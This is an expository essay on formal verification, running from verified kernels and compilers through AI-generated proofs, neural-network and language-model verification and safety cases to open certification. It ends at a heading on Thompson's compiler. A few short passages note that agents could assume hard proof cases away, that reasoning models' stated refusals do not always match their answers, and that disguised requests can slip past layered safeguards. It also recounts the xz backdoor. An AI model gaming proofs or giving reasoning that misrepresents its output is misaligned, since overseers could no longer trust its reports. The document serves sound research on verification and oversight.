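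Suppose the program opened a laboratory's doors if it found a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the doors would stay shut forever, but no proof from ZFC could show this to a certifier. The certifier could add the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, which would then be part of the trusted base. It could also require a memory limit, which would make the machine finite and guarantee that a proof exists, though the proof might be very long. Or it could refuse the program. Logicians designed the known examples to be unprovable, so a certifier would lose little by refusing them.

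## What it costs to prove large programs correct

When a certifier has no proof that a safe program is safe, the reason is usually that the proof would take too much work to write, and rarely that no proof exists. For years the standard example of how much work a proof takes was seL4, the core of an operating system, which is about 8,700 lines long.

### seL4 and CompCert

Klein (2009) describes the proof of seL4 as the first formal proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. The proof shows that the C code always follows a high-level specification, which rules out crashes and unsafe operations and lets people predict what the kernel will do in every situation.

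The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Its members wrote the proof by hand for the theorem prover Isabelle. The proof covered 7,500 lines of C but not the boot or assembly code. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years, of which about 20 were for verification.

The team wrote an abstract model of what each operation should do, a more detailed executable model, and the C code. It then proved that the executable model does nothing the abstract model forbids, and that the C code does nothing the executable model forbids. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy*, a 2019 set of slides by Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's designers, gives 8 person-years and 120,000 lines for the first proof, and 3 person-years and 50,000 lines for the second. Much of the remaining time went into research and new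 tools.

The same slides put the cost of seL4 at about $400 per line of code. An earlier kernel of the same family, without a proof, cost about $100 per line. Green Hills Integrity, a kernel certified by traditional methods, cost about $1,000. Proof was therefore cheaper than the most demanding conventional certification, but several times as expensive as ordinary careful programming. In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser had attributed the extra expense to people writing nearly all of the proof by hand. At $400 a line, a kernel the size of Linux, about 40 million lines, would cost about $16 billion.

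CompCert, the other landmark, is a C compiler with a correctness proof in Rocq (formerly Coq), another system for writing and checking formal proofs. For every source program S whose behaviour the C language defines, the theorem is roughly:

Behaviours(compile(S)) ⊆ Behaviours(S)

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the binaries it produces do only what the source program allows. Tolmach and Klaus summarise the method as proving that each construct of the language translates correctly, then extending the result to whole programs by induction on their structure. The proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). But they are reusable, because a proof about any C program's source code also applies to its compiled binary.

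### Why the proofs are so long

A kernel needs many invariants, such as "every entry in this table points to an object of the right type", and every operation has to preserve all of them. With 50 invariants and 100 operations, there are 5,000 cases to prove. Most are trivial, but each new invariant adds 100 more, and engineers often discover that they need one only when a proof gets stuck, as happened with the drone whose climbs lasted two cycles. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software that AI agents wrote and verified, attributes much of the work to formulating such conditions, choosing ways to store data that suit the prover, and working out why a proof failed.

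Memory causes another difficulty. Two pointers in a C program may lead to the same place, so a write through one can change what the program later reads through the other. A proof about a function has to show that it leaves everyone else's data alone. Separation logic makes this manageable with the following rule:

If {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

Here {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards. The star joins descriptions of separate parts of memory. Once someone proves what a function does to its own part, the rule guarantees that any fact R about the rest stays true. Someone still has to describe exactly which memory each function uses.

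Concurrent code is even harder to verify. Suppose two threads each read a counter, add one and write the result back. If both read before either writes, the counter goes up by one instead of two. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such threads in about 5.6 trillion. An invariant such as "only the thread holding the lock may change the counter" saves the prover from listing these orderings, but every step of every thread must preserve it. The seL4 team avoided most of this problem by verifying a version of the kernel that runs on a single processor core.

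After a program has been proved correct, adding a field to a data structure may take a programmer a minute, but the change can break every proof that mentions the structure. Someone then has to find out which proofs failed because they relied on the old layout and which failed because the new code is wrong.

### From fuzz tests to theorems

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would remove most of this labour. He argued that language models suit the job unusually well because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they produce, and they can then try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had described an earlier stage, when Claude completed many complex proof steps but needed a person to manage the project.

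Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a much larger effort. Working with the start-up Theorem, the company had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Developers write a short program, called a harness, that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of a library's functions. The proofs covered 239 of these harnesses, or entry points, all from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

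A harness already contains most of a specification. A tester runs it on some inputs and hopes that none causes a crash. The theorem makes the same claim about all of them. If B is the compiled test program and x is its input, it has roughly this form:

∀x (|x| < 64 MB → ExitsNormally(B, x))

"Exits normally" means the program finishes without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proof treats x as unknown, follows the machine instructions, splits into cases at branches and uses an invariant for each loop, as the drone proof did.

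Assertions can make such a theorem stronger. An assertion is a condition written into the program, which stops if the condition is false. A harness might compress its input, decompress the result and assert that the decompressed data matches the input. Proving that this assertion never fails would prove that the library can recover any file it compresses, up to the size limit.

The proofs, written in Rocq, are long. For cJSON, a library that reads and writes a common text format for data, 391 lines of C required about 630,000 lines of proof, or about 1,600 per line of C, compared with fewer than 30 for seL4. The comparison is a little unfair because a proof about a binary deals with individual machine instructions and must also cover the C library code the program uses, and because AI systems write longer proofs than people do. Still, at the seL4 team's pace of about 10,000 lines per person-year,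 the cJSON proof alone would have taken 63 person-years.

A proof's length matters less when no person reads it, but it still affects how a certificate could be distributed. Necula and Lee's packet filters came with proofs about three times as large as their code, small enough to send with every copy. Few devices could reasonably download and check hundreds of thousands of lines of proof before running a small parser. A certifier could check the proof once and sign the program's hash, but the device would then rely on the certifier instead of checking the proof itself.

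To test whether the method catches mistakes, the team planted seven bugs. The proof method caught all seven, while random testing missed five. If a fault appears only when a four-byte field has one particular value, a purely random input triggers it about once in four billion tries. A proof has to cover every possible value, and a prover cannot complete a proof of a false theorem. Seven bugs chosen by the experimenters are a small sample, but Claude also found real bugs in the libraries that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases it patched the code before proving it.

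The guarantee is narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests:

- The binaries are for RISC-V, an open and fairly simple processor design, and the proofs rely on a model of that processor and of Linux.
- Each program has a single thread and is statically linked, meaning that the binary includes all the library code it uses.
- Inputs must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The theorems concern particular entry points, so a function that no harness calls could still contain any bug at all.

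Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, usually with a different C library that the system loads separately. The theorem does not apply to their copy of cJSON because it is a different binary. The proof is still good evidence about their copy, since many bugs in C source code would show up on any processor.

All 239 entry points also shared one statement to prove, "this program exits normally". The work could probably grow so large so quickly because nobody had to decide what each library ought to compute. But the guarantee is fairly weak, since a harness with no assertions would pass even if the JSON library returned an empty result for every file.

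### Moving to ordinary processors

In mid-September 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 began a project to formally verify binaries for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. They published their first results on 30 October. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete run of a Linux program, from when the system loads it until it exits.

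The base version of RISC-V has 47 instructions, but x86 has well over a thousand. glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, adds to the difficulty. Before a program's main function starts, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the simpler library in Anthropic's project, does on RISC-V. It also has several versions of common routines and uses the one that suits the processor. On RISC-V, musl's routine for comparing two strings has 14 instructions with 4 branches. The version that glibc used on Zellic's machine has 316 instructions with 45 jumps, and includes instructions that handle many bytes at once.

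Zellic's theorem covers every run of the program, but it promises a specified ending only for runs that reach the main function. It allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, while limiting what it may do before that, such as what it may print. The proof also rests on several assumptions:

- The processor matches the one in the team's development machine.
- The small block of code that Linux maps into every process is either the exact version on the test system or absent.
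- Linux never refuses a request for memory.
- Nothing outside the program interferes with it.
- Nobody has changed glibc's optional settings.

The assumption about the processor creates a problem for certificates that name a program by its hash. The same file can execute different instructions on two computers because glibc selects different routines for different processors. The certificate would also have to name the permitted processors, or the proof would have to cover every routine that glibc might select.

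Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind used agents in a system called AlphaProof Code to verify a harder property, the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. They put the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) cites about 6.5 million from the accompanying paper. The work took four weeks.

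The binary was a small command-line program, linked with Signal's own library and compiled for 64-bit ARM processors, the type found in most phones. The proof covers how two people set up a session and exchange messages. It leaves out key generation and does not verify the whole library.

Because "exits normally" doesn't cover secrecy, the researchers had to define what an attacker can do and what must stay hidden. They considered confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy (stealing today's keys does not expose earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become safe again after a theft). Their results apply to attackers with ordinary computers and depend on assumptions about the underlying cryptography. Against a future quantum computer, they proved only that the initial handshake stays secret, and they used a symbolic model, which assumes that encryption can't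 be broken without the key.

The trusted part, made up of the security specifications and the description of the processor, is about 26,000 lines long. That is far shorter than the proof, but still a lot for people to read. The team tested the trusted part by restoring two old bugs in copies of the program, and each time obtained a machine-checked proof that the faulty binary violated one of the security theorems. This test is valuable because an empty or contradictory specification would not have caught the bugs. The agents also marked about 1 per cent of the codebase for closer human review.

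### What a proof costs now

The clearest cost figures are for cryptographic code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), AI agents generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof, at an estimated average of a few dollars per line of Rust code. Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, wrote most of the proofs. Another system, from *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), verified a widely used elliptic-curve cryptography library, whose users include Signal, in 11.4 hours for $466.99 in AI charges.

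A few dollars a line is about a hundredth of seL4's cost per line, but the seL4 figure includes design and programming, whereas the $466.99 covers only the use of the AI system. People had already given the system precise contracts for the library's main functions and a set of trusted facts. The proof also covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors. Cryptographic functions are a favourable case for verification because mathematicians have already defined what they should compute.

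AI also saves a lot of time on software whose proofs are less obvious. Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, verified the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. The 39,000-line proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a 7,800-line compiler proof took about 96 hours, while a comparable proof written by hand had taken several months.

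*CompCert4Lean* (November 2026) described how coding agents working in parallel had translated CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. Translating a proof is easier than finding one, since the original already contains the invariants and the structure of the argument. But proof maintenance is often this kind of work, with thousands of details changing while the argument stays the same. AI may therefore reduce the effort of maintaining a proof at least as much as the effort of writing it.

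### What still grows with the size of the program

A project needs more specifications when it aims to prove more than the absence of crashes. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), agents write and repair proofs about a file-compression library. They may propose changes to the specifications, but a person has to approve each one. Otherwise an agent could get past a difficult proof by assuming that the difficult case never happens. Human approval of each change is feasible for a project with 22 function proofs, but one with 10,000 functions would need either many reviewers or a way to state what matters in a few top-level theorems and leave everything below them to machines.

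Top-level theorems are the more promising route. For example, nobody needs to read the internal contracts of the elliptic-curve library, because a wrong one would only make the proof of the main contract fail. This works as long as the whole program has a short description. A browser or an office suite does not, because it has thousands of features and correct behaviour must be defined for each one.

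Proofs that separate components are correct do not automatically prove that the whole system is correct. If one component is proved to send messages of up to 64 kilobytes, and the next is proved correct only for messages of up to 32, both proofs can be valid and the components can still fail together. A project of 123 components has 7,503 possible pairs, though in a well-designed system most pairs never interact. Threads make interactions harder to rule out, which is one reason the Anthropic and Zellic proofs are both limited to single-threaded programs.

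Updates also invalidate proofs about binaries more often than proofs about source code. A new version of the compiler can change every instruction in a program even when its source stays the same, so the old proof doesn't cover the new binary. Popular software may change several times a day. At three dollars a line, proving a library of 100,000 lines from scratch would cost $300,000, which is affordable once but not after every edit. Repairing only the affected proofs should cost far less.

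Signal's developers already do this on a small scale. They run formal proofs automatically whenever someone changes the core of a new encryption component, and get a warning if the change breaks an invariant. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that Signal's own engineers maintain and extend these proofs as part of their normal work.

Finally, the mathematical model has to match the real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate the main implementation of Python into Lean, function by function. The agents test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and another agent reviews it. By 9 November the agents had written 613,318 lines, and 16 per cent of the implementation had passed review. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the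 interpreter or corrupt memory.

That is an excellent result for finding bugs, but the theorems are about the copies, and a copy could match the original on every tested input yet differ on a rare input that matters. Tolmach and Klaus therefore prefer a mechanical translator based on a precise definition of the programming language. Correcting a mistake in one of its rules fixes every translation that used that rule, whereas an AI system may make a different mistake in each function. Proofs about binaries avoid translating the program, but they need a correct model of the processor.

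### What "formally verified" covers

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), the software engineer Alperen Keles, who is optimistic about these methods, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the program they concern. When a verified kernel took years of work, a group's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile, other researchers examined the result, and later projects built on it. Even so, seL4 and CompCert had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the volume of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, far more than such informal scrutiny can handle.

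Keles also thinks a bug report is easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the input and watch the program fail. A proof covers every input, and one mistake in a definition, the machine model or the checker can undermine all of it. Some parts of a program also have no uniform definition of correctness. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, which people judge by comfort and taste.

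The main theorem about a compression program written in Lean guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), an AI agent ran the program 105 million times with altered inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is remarkable for software of this kind. The agent did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

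Leip's answer to this kind of objection is that people pay for the checker and the machine model once and can then use them for many programs. Let F be the cost of building and validating these shared parts, n the number of programs that use them, R the cost of reviewing one program's specification, and G the cost of generating its proof. The average cost per program is then:

F/n + R + G

Reuse reduces F/n, and better AI reduces G. R is small for a standard property such as the absence of crashes, because the same statement applies to every program. R was large for Signal, and a certifier of medical or banking software would face it again for each product and each change in the rules.

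Reuse also makes the shared model easier to trust, because each new project is another chance to find a mistake in it. But a mistake that nobody finds affects every certificate that depends on the model. RISC-V is in the best position because a task group maintains an official formal model of the processor. The Ethereum Foundation describes proofs that use this model, though anyone relying on those proofs must also trust the tool that translates the model into Lean. For x86, F is not quite a one-time effort, because manufacturers keep adding instructions, and glibc may start to use them in its next release.

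## What can be proved about neural networks

A certifier would learn little about a neural network from proofs like those for Signal and cJSON. Networks of the same design run on the same code but behave differently because their weights differ.

One network small enough to analyse by hand takes two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b)

The function ReLU returns a positive number unchanged and 0 for a negative one. Suppose a rule requires y to be at most 1. This network obeys the rule, but changing the weight on the last term from 1 to 3 makes y reach 3 when b = 1. A proof that the code multiplies and adds correctly is valid for both versions, so a certifier could not use it to tell them apart.

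### Proving a bound on a tiny network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a rule for all inputs. It can start with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the range it must lie in:

- a − b lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 1.
- b lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(b).
- Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2.

The bound y ≤ 2 is sound, because no input produces a larger output, but loose. If a ≥ b, then y = (a − b) + b = a. Otherwise y = 0 + b = b. The network therefore outputs the larger of its two inputs, which is at most 1. Interval arithmetic gives 2 because it adds the largest value of a − b, which requires b = 0, to the largest value of b, which is 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such results "stupid mistakes", but adds that these methods work well in practice.

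Splitting the range of b into pieces tightens the bound. If b is at most 0.5, then y ≤ 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If b is at least 0.5, then a − b is at most 0.5, and y ≤ 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1.5 always holds. With k equal pieces the bound is 1 + 1/k, so a hundred pieces give y ≤ 1.01, but no finite number of pieces gives y ≤ 1. Splitting is also impractical when there are many inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each input's range in half gives about 10⁹²⁴ cases.

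It helps to keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + b = (a + b + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

This gives the same bound without any splitting. The verifier can then split on the sign of a − b instead of the size of b. y equals a in one case and b in the other, and the two cases together prove y ≤ 1. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds with such splits, but a network with n ReLUs may need up to 2ⁿ cases.

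*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to confirm that a given input breaks a rule, but every known method of finding such an input, or ruling one out, takes exponential time in the worst case. The paper's tool did much better than that on real networks. It proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, while earlier tools had managed about 10 to 20 hidden nodes. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The tool considered a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only when it had to, and many ReLUs turned out not to matter.

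Researchers proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They could write this rule down because the network's five inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed. An image classifier's inputs are pixel brightnesses, and nobody can write a formula for the set of all pictures that contain a pedestrian.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

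Researchers who verify image classifiers mostly prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take a picture c that the network labels correctly, and prove that small changes to it never change the label:

∀x (|xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i → label(x) = label(c))

The formula covers the surroundings of one picture. It does not guarantee anything about the next picture the camera takes.

An annual competition measures progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94 per cent of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.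 Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months using Claude Code, came a close second.

The benchmarks vary enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The craft settles into stable flight from a given region of states |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same class |
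| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the position of the other aircraft |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 in every pixel |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to between one and all 150,528 input values |

VGG16's size is a little misleading, because when only one input value may change, most of its calculation hardly varies. The transformers, which use the architecture behind language models, are tiny because their designers cut down the layers to make verification feasible.

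Guarantees are partial even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One benchmark's developers trained a classifier for small photographs that labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and their verifier could certify 66 per cent of the images against changes of 2/255 per pixel. Another classifier, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, was right on 57.7 per cent and certifiably robust on 34.6 per cent. Across six such networks, the verifier reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds on about 5 per cent of problems.

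The verifiers are also a large part of what must be trusted. Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from one early-stage tool, which had a last-minute bug, 94 from the tool that came fourth, and one from the winner. A wrong claim of safety can also go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. The organisers would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate checker could test, as in proof-carrying code, but the competition does not yet require this. Many verification methods also assume exact real arithmetic, but both the verifier and the deployed network round their numbers, so a rule that holds by a very thin margin in the proof may fail when the network runs.

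### Language models

Verification of language models still relies mainly on probing and testing, as Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues observe in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026). The few stronger results are narrow.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token (a word or part of a word) when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. The researchers could certify this for 45 of 50 samples when they compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they included the whole vocabulary. These results fall short of proof because they rely partly on an error estimate from sampling, which the researchers doubled for safety. The permitted changes are also only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, so in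 effect the certified region contains no other text that a user could type.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes the prompt, which lets it compute sound bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply for models with up to 70 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before writing one. The verifier explores the tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished reply, and a separate program checks the finished ones. Suppose the finished replies that pass have a total probability of 0.55, those that fail have 0.15, and the unexplored rest has 0.30. The probability of an acceptable reply is then between 0.55 and 0.85.

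The researchers used 300 adversarial prompts for each task and called a prompt safe if the chance of an acceptable reply was at least 90 per cent. In the test for toxic language, Llama-3.3-70B was provably risky on 279 prompts and provably safe on one, with 20 undecided. Qwen3-30B was provably risky on 93 and provably safe on 74.

This is an advance because the bounds apply to the actual weights of fairly large models. But a "safe" prompt may still produce a toxic reply one time in ten, a reply counts as toxic only if a particular classifier flags it, and replies were limited to 32 tokens. Each bound also covers only one prompt, and a chatbot has too many possible prompts to certify one by one.

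### Turning the network into ordinary code

Tegmark and Omohundro hope to avoid verifying networks by extracting what the networks have learned. The tiny network is an ideal case. Once somebody notices that it computes max(a, b), one line of ordinary code can replace it, and the bound y ≤ 1 is obvious.

Training rarely produces such round numbers. A trained version might compute 1.02 × ReLU(a − b) + 0.99 × ReLU(b), which differs from max(a, b) by up to 0.02. Engineers could keep the network and prove that it stays this close to the program, or discard the network and deploy the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro prefer. The proof then concerns only the code, so a mistake in the extraction may make the system less capable but cannot make it violate the specification.

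Researchers have extracted programs from networks that each learned one simple task. *Opening the AI black box* (2024) presents a fully automatic tool that turns simple learned algorithms into Python, and calls this a "modest first step". *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts short programs from transformers that were each trained on one synthetic task. The programs are written in a small language designed to match how transformers compute. The paper's evidence is strongest for transformers that also succeed on inputs longer than those they were trained on. It is not yet known whether language models contain similar sub-programs. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts readable programs from a special "Discrete Transformer".

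Another approach is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero. They could then isolate small circuits for several hand-made tasks, with parts that matched natural concepts. Sparser models were easier to understand but less capable, and the method was hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, by describing the inputs on which each one matters. This did not work for dense models.

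Understanding a network can also shorten a proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. The more the researchers understood about a network, the less computation the proof needed. Their main obstacle was the small part of each calculation that they could not explain. A proof has to assume the worst about each unexplained part, and these worst-case assumptions add up.

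An explanation that fits the examples may also be fragile. Earlier researchers had identified two components of GPT-2 that detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested whether each component kept its focus when the numbers representing a sentence changed slightly. They could certify this for one component in all 60 test sentences, but for the other in only one sentence. The second component may still be stable, but the failure to certify it is a reason not to base a safety argument on it.

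Extracting a program from a neural network works for tasks with short algorithms, but there is no evidence yet that it works for most of what a language model can do. A model's knowledge of medicine, for example, may consist of millions of facts and loose associations that no short program captures. Even if someone did extract a program from it, there would still be no specification of sound medical advice to check the program against.

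A network can also be built from its specification. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes the weights of small networks this way, and a certificate identifies the inputs on which each network is exact. The method will still certify a wrong network if the specification is wrong, for example because it contains last year's tax rates. The network fails without warning on inputs outside the certified set, so it needs a guard that rejects them.

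### Checking actions instead of the network

A guard can also check the network's output, as the gate on the drone's motors and the travel agent's Airlock do, so the network itself doesn't have to be verified. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this arrangement for AI that nobody can interpret, provided it supplies a safety proof with each action it recommends.

A guard can check some rules using only the action and its own records, such as whether an address is on a list, total spending stays within a budget, or a DNA order has a valid signature. Checking rules about an action's consequences requires a model of the world, even for a drone.

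The earlier drone stopped rising as soon as its controller stopped commanding a climb. A real one has momentum. Suppose it is at 110 metres, climbing at 8 metres per second, and its motors can reduce that speed by at most 2 metres per second each second. Before it stops it will rise another 8² / (2 × 2) = 16 metres, to 126. A guard that waits until the drone nears 120 metres is too late, because no available action can then prevent a violation. The guard has to keep the drone within a set S of states that are legal now and from which it can always remain legal:

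∀s ∈ S ∃u ∀d: f(s, u, d) ∈ S

Here u is an action the guard can choose, d is any disturbance the model allows, such as wind, and f is the model that gives the next state. If a heavy load halves the drone's braking power, the 16 metres become 32, and the guard's proof no longer applies to that drone.

S is hard to find for complicated machines, so researchers sometimes train a small network to mark it out and then verify that network. One of the 2026 competition's benchmarks does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must prove the property for every state within bounds, and its analysis includes the machine's dynamics. Another contest, described by Sasaki et al., covers how networks and the systems they steer behave over time in a closed loop.

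These methods give strong guarantees when f is a few equations of motion, but nobody has an f for how a patient responds to a chatbot's advice, so a guard for text usually has to judge the words themselves. The sentence classifier in the competition is a small example, and its designers suggest that such verified models could filter the text of larger language systems. One version recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. But the classifier's input is a list of 30 numbers that a much larger, unverified network produces from the sentence. The proof covers a box in the space of those numbers, and a new wording of the question may fall outside it.

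Guards also protect only the systems that include them. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters.

### Evidence short of proof

Since nobody can prove the broad claims people want to make about advanced AI, certifiers have to rely on evaluations and on arguments built from them. Statistics can put a limit on what a clean test result means. If a model gives no harmful answers in n independent attempts at the same prompt, then with 99 per cent confidence its chance of giving one is at most

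1 − 0.005^(1/n)

This is the standard Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies to language models. For 1,000 clean attempts, the limit is about 0.5 per cent. An evaluator would need about 530,000 clean attempts to lower it to one in 100,000, the example threshold that Wasil and colleagues give for AI-enabled biological weapons. Those attempts would still cover only one prompt under one set of conditions. In Nazeri and colleagues' example, a model gave no harmful answers at one randomness setting and four at a higher one.

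They also developed a search for harmful answers that adds up their exact probabilities. The total is a proven lower bound on the chance of harm. It can justify refusing a certificate but not granting one, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. A developer might argue that a model cannot help an amateur make a pathogen because it refuses such requests, a filter catches most of the answers that get through, and staff review suspicious accounts. If each safeguard misses one attempt in a hundred, one attempt in a million succeeds when the failures are independent, but one in a hundred succeeds when the same disguised requests get past all three. The assessor has to judge which figure is closer to the truth, and separate test scores for each safeguard do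 not show how often they fail together.

Some safety cases may also assume that a model's written reasoning is a good guide to its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this on two reasoning models. When the reasoning included a decision to refuse a request for toxic text, the answer was provably risky in only 5.8 per cent of cases for one model and 3.0 per cent for the other. The assumption was much less reliable in programming tasks. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was provably risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

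Formal proof can still support individual claims in a safety case, for instance that a guard blocks every unlisted address. The conclusion about the whole system remains the judgement of an assessor, who can sign it together with a hash of the weights. Any further training changes the hash, and someone then has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

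## Open certification, from published source to running program

An assessor's signature on a file's hash lets a machine recognise an approved program, but other people have to trust the assessor that the program deserved approval. Open certification publishes the source code, the rule and the certificate, so anyone can repeat the assessment and dispute it. For example, if the rule forbids a data centre's chips from sending data to unlisted addresses, the centre's customers and rivals can look for loopholes in both the program and the rule.

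A program would go through seven steps:

1. The developer publishes the source code.
2. Reviewers study the code, or someone proves that it meets the rule.
3. Several parties compile the code independently and compare their binaries.
4. They compute the binary's hash.
5. The certifier signs the hash.
6. The certifier enters the signed hash in a public log whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed.
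7. The machine runs only binaries whose hashes are in the log.

### The xz backdoor

Publishing source code does not ensure that anyone reads it. In 2024 an attacker nearly gained secret access to Linux servers around the world through xz, a free compression program whose code had been public for years.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs how the attacker gained control of the project. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project useful changes, including a fix for an apparent problem with reproducing its builds. Other accounts, probably fakes, pressed the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand the project over to someone with more time. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing releases.

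On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added disguised machine code to the project's test files. Compression software often comes with damaged or unusual files for testing, and these have no readable source, so nobody was likely to review them carefully. The next day, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 as an archive containing an altered build script that was not in the public repository. When a distribution such as Debian or Fedora compiled the archive, the script extracted the machine code and put it in xz's library. On those systems, the program that handles remote logins loads this library, so the attacker could have run commands on a server without logging in.

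Freund, a database developer, disclosed the attack on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after noticing that failed logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. By then, the infected versions had spread mostly to pre-release systems.

The release had a valid signature because Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer. Independent compilation would not have exposed the backdoor either, since everyone who compiled the archive the same way would have got the same infected binary. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes compiling both the archive and the repository and comparing the two binaries. Comparing the source files instead would raise too many false alarms, because release archives often contain extra generated files for good reasons. Malka's test would probably have caught this attack, but it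 would not catch an attacker who also put the malicious script in the repository and relied on nobody reading it.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes that several people review each software module and that certifiers also test its behaviour in an isolated environment. More reviewers would have made Jia Tan's task harder, but the isolated test might have missed the backdoor because the script acted only during certain Linux package builds and the injected code could detect some debugging tools.

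A proof that decompression recovers the original file, like the one for the Lean compression program, would not have ruled out the backdoor, because the library with the backdoor could still satisfy that theorem. The specification would also have to require that the library change nothing outside its own part of memory.

### Thompson's compiler

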